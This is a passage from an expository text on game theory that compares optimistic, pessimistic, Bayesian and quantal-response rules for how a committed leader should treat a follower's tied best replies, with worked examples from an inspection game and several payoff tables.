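The main argument for optimism is that the leader can usually make the good reply strictly better for the follower by giving up very little. This supports moving off the tie rather than relying on a kind follower. It also assumes that followers notice small differences. If 12 per cent of inspectees ignored the incentive to comply at an inspection rate of 0.11, the inspector would lose more than 1 on average, compared with 0.11 if everyone complied. The equilibrium argument for a kind follower also depends on the leader being able to move off the tie.

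Pessimism is most useful when the leader has no such move and must accept whatever the followers choose, as with some bundled patrols or with several followers who can settle on different equilibria. Suppose a commitment leaves a follower tied between replies worth 10 and −1,000 to the leader, and a safe alternative is worth 6. The tie is better only if the chance of the bad reply is below 4 in 1,010, or about 0.4 per cent. The lowest share of harmful choices in Charness and Rabin's tied games was 6 per cent.

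An indifferent follower has no motive to harm the leader, which counts against the pessimistic assumption. But it has no motive to help either, and in the pirate games followers rarely chose the door the leader preferred. A follower who wants to hurt the leader isn't indifferent, so the leader should include that motive in the follower's payoffs.

Pessimism can also lower the leader's expected payoff. If the bad reply is worth 5 instead of −1,000, the leader in the same example should choose the tie whenever the chance of the bad reply is below 80 per cent. A pessimist still takes the safe 6, because the rule is to plan for the worst best reply regardless of how likely it is.

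### One tie under five rules

Intermediate models give some weight to both good and bad replies. Suppose the leader must choose between a safe action, which is worth 6 whatever the follower does, and a risky action with these possible replies:

| Reply to the risky action | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 |
| Second | 10 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | −3 | 2 |

The first three replies are tied, and the fourth costs the follower 1. The leader can't randomise or adjust the risky action. The rules then give these scores:

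| Rule | Score of the risky action | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10 | Risky |
| Pessimistic | 1 | Safe |
| Half the weight on the best tied reply, half on the worst | 5.5 | Safe |
| Equal probability for each tied reply | 7 | Risky |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 5.91 | Safe |
| Quantal response, λ = 2 | 6.57 | Risky |

The leader can give a fixed weight w to the best tied reply and 1 − w to the worst. The risky action then scores 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w, and the leader should choose it if w is above 5/9. This rule is simple, but it leaves out every reply between the best and the worst, and the score doesn't depend on how many replies are good.

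The Bayesian approach averages the leader's payoff over the tied replies, using a *belief* that gives a **probability distribution** over the best-reply set for every commitment. *Existence of solutions for deterministic bilevel games under a general Bayesian approach* (Salas and Svensson, 2020) credits this approach to a 1996 paper by Mallozzi and Morgan. Optimism and pessimism are special cases that put all the probability on the tied reply that is best or worst for the leader. In the example game, the leader should choose the risky action if the chance of the third reply is below 4/9.

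Salas and Svensson call a belief "neutral" if it spreads probability evenly over the best-reply set. It suits a leader who knows nothing about the follower's habits, but in a finite game the result depends on how the analyst lists the replies. If the third reply were listed as two separate replies with the same payoffs, the risky action's neutral score would fall from 7 to 5.5, and the leader would switch to the safe action. Quantal response has the same problem, but pessimism, optimism and the fixed-weight rule don't, because they use only the best and worst payoffs, which stay the same.

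A belief can also change with the commitment, so it fits Charness and Rabin's results better than a single weight does. When the first mover had been generous, 94 per cent of responders chose the option that was better for the first mover, but only 17 per cent did in the three-person games. A leader who used one weight for both situations would be far off in at least one of them.

Under quantal response, the fourth reply matters even though it is not a best reply. With λ = 1, the follower chooses each tied reply about 30 per cent of the time and the fourth about 11 per cent. The risky action is better when λ is above ln 3 (about 1.1). Like the tolerance δ, λ depends on the units of the follower's payoffs, so a value estimated in dollars has to be divided by 100 if the payoffs are in cents.

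### When the choice of rule matters

The optimistic, pessimistic, fixed-weight and probability rules differ only at ties, and how the leader should handle a tie depends on whether it can be broken.

In the inspection game, if there is any fixed positive chance that the inspectee cheats at the tie, the inspector does better by inspecting slightly more often. The same is true under a fixed-weight rule that puts any weight on the worst reply. Both rules therefore lead to a rate just above 1/10, as pessimism does, and have the same problem that no rate is best. Salas and Svensson prove that a best commitment exists if the belief about the follower's reply changes continuously with the commitment and the usual conditions on costs and choices hold. The continuity condition fails in the inspection game, because the belief has to jump from certain cheating below the tie to certain compliance above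 it.

Quantal response says how far to move. Complying beats cheating by 10x − 1 at an inspection rate of x, so the model gives the probability of cheating as 1/(1 + exp(λ(10x − 1))). The inspector can then weigh the cost of more inspections against the lower chance of cheating:

| Precision λ | Best inspection rate | Chance of cheating | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.3% | −0.63 |
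| 10 | 0.17 | 0.1% | −0.18 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.01% | −0.11 |

At the tie, the inspector gets −4.85 however precise the inspectee is. Rahman and colleagues prove that a quantal leader always has a best commitment in a finite game, because its payoff changes continuously with the commitment. They also prove that the leader's best payoff approaches the optimistic value H as λ grows, if the leader can get arbitrarily close to H using commitments to which the follower has a unique best reply.

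A less precise follower isn't always worse for the leader. The inspector does worst against an inspectee who acts completely at random. But in Rahman and colleagues' networks, the defender did worst against a moderately imprecise attacker (λ near 0.5), because a nearly random attacker often picked poor targets.

When the leader can't break the tie, the intermediate rules can lead to different choices from both extremes and from one another, as they do for the risky action. The best choice then depends on how likely the bad reply is, which the leader can estimate only from evidence about similar followers. Without such evidence, the leader can still calculate the probability at which its choice would change. For the risky action, that probability is 44 per cent if the follower always plays a best reply, so a leader who believes the probability of a bad reply is between 10 and 30 per cent can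 choose the risky action without settling on an exact number.
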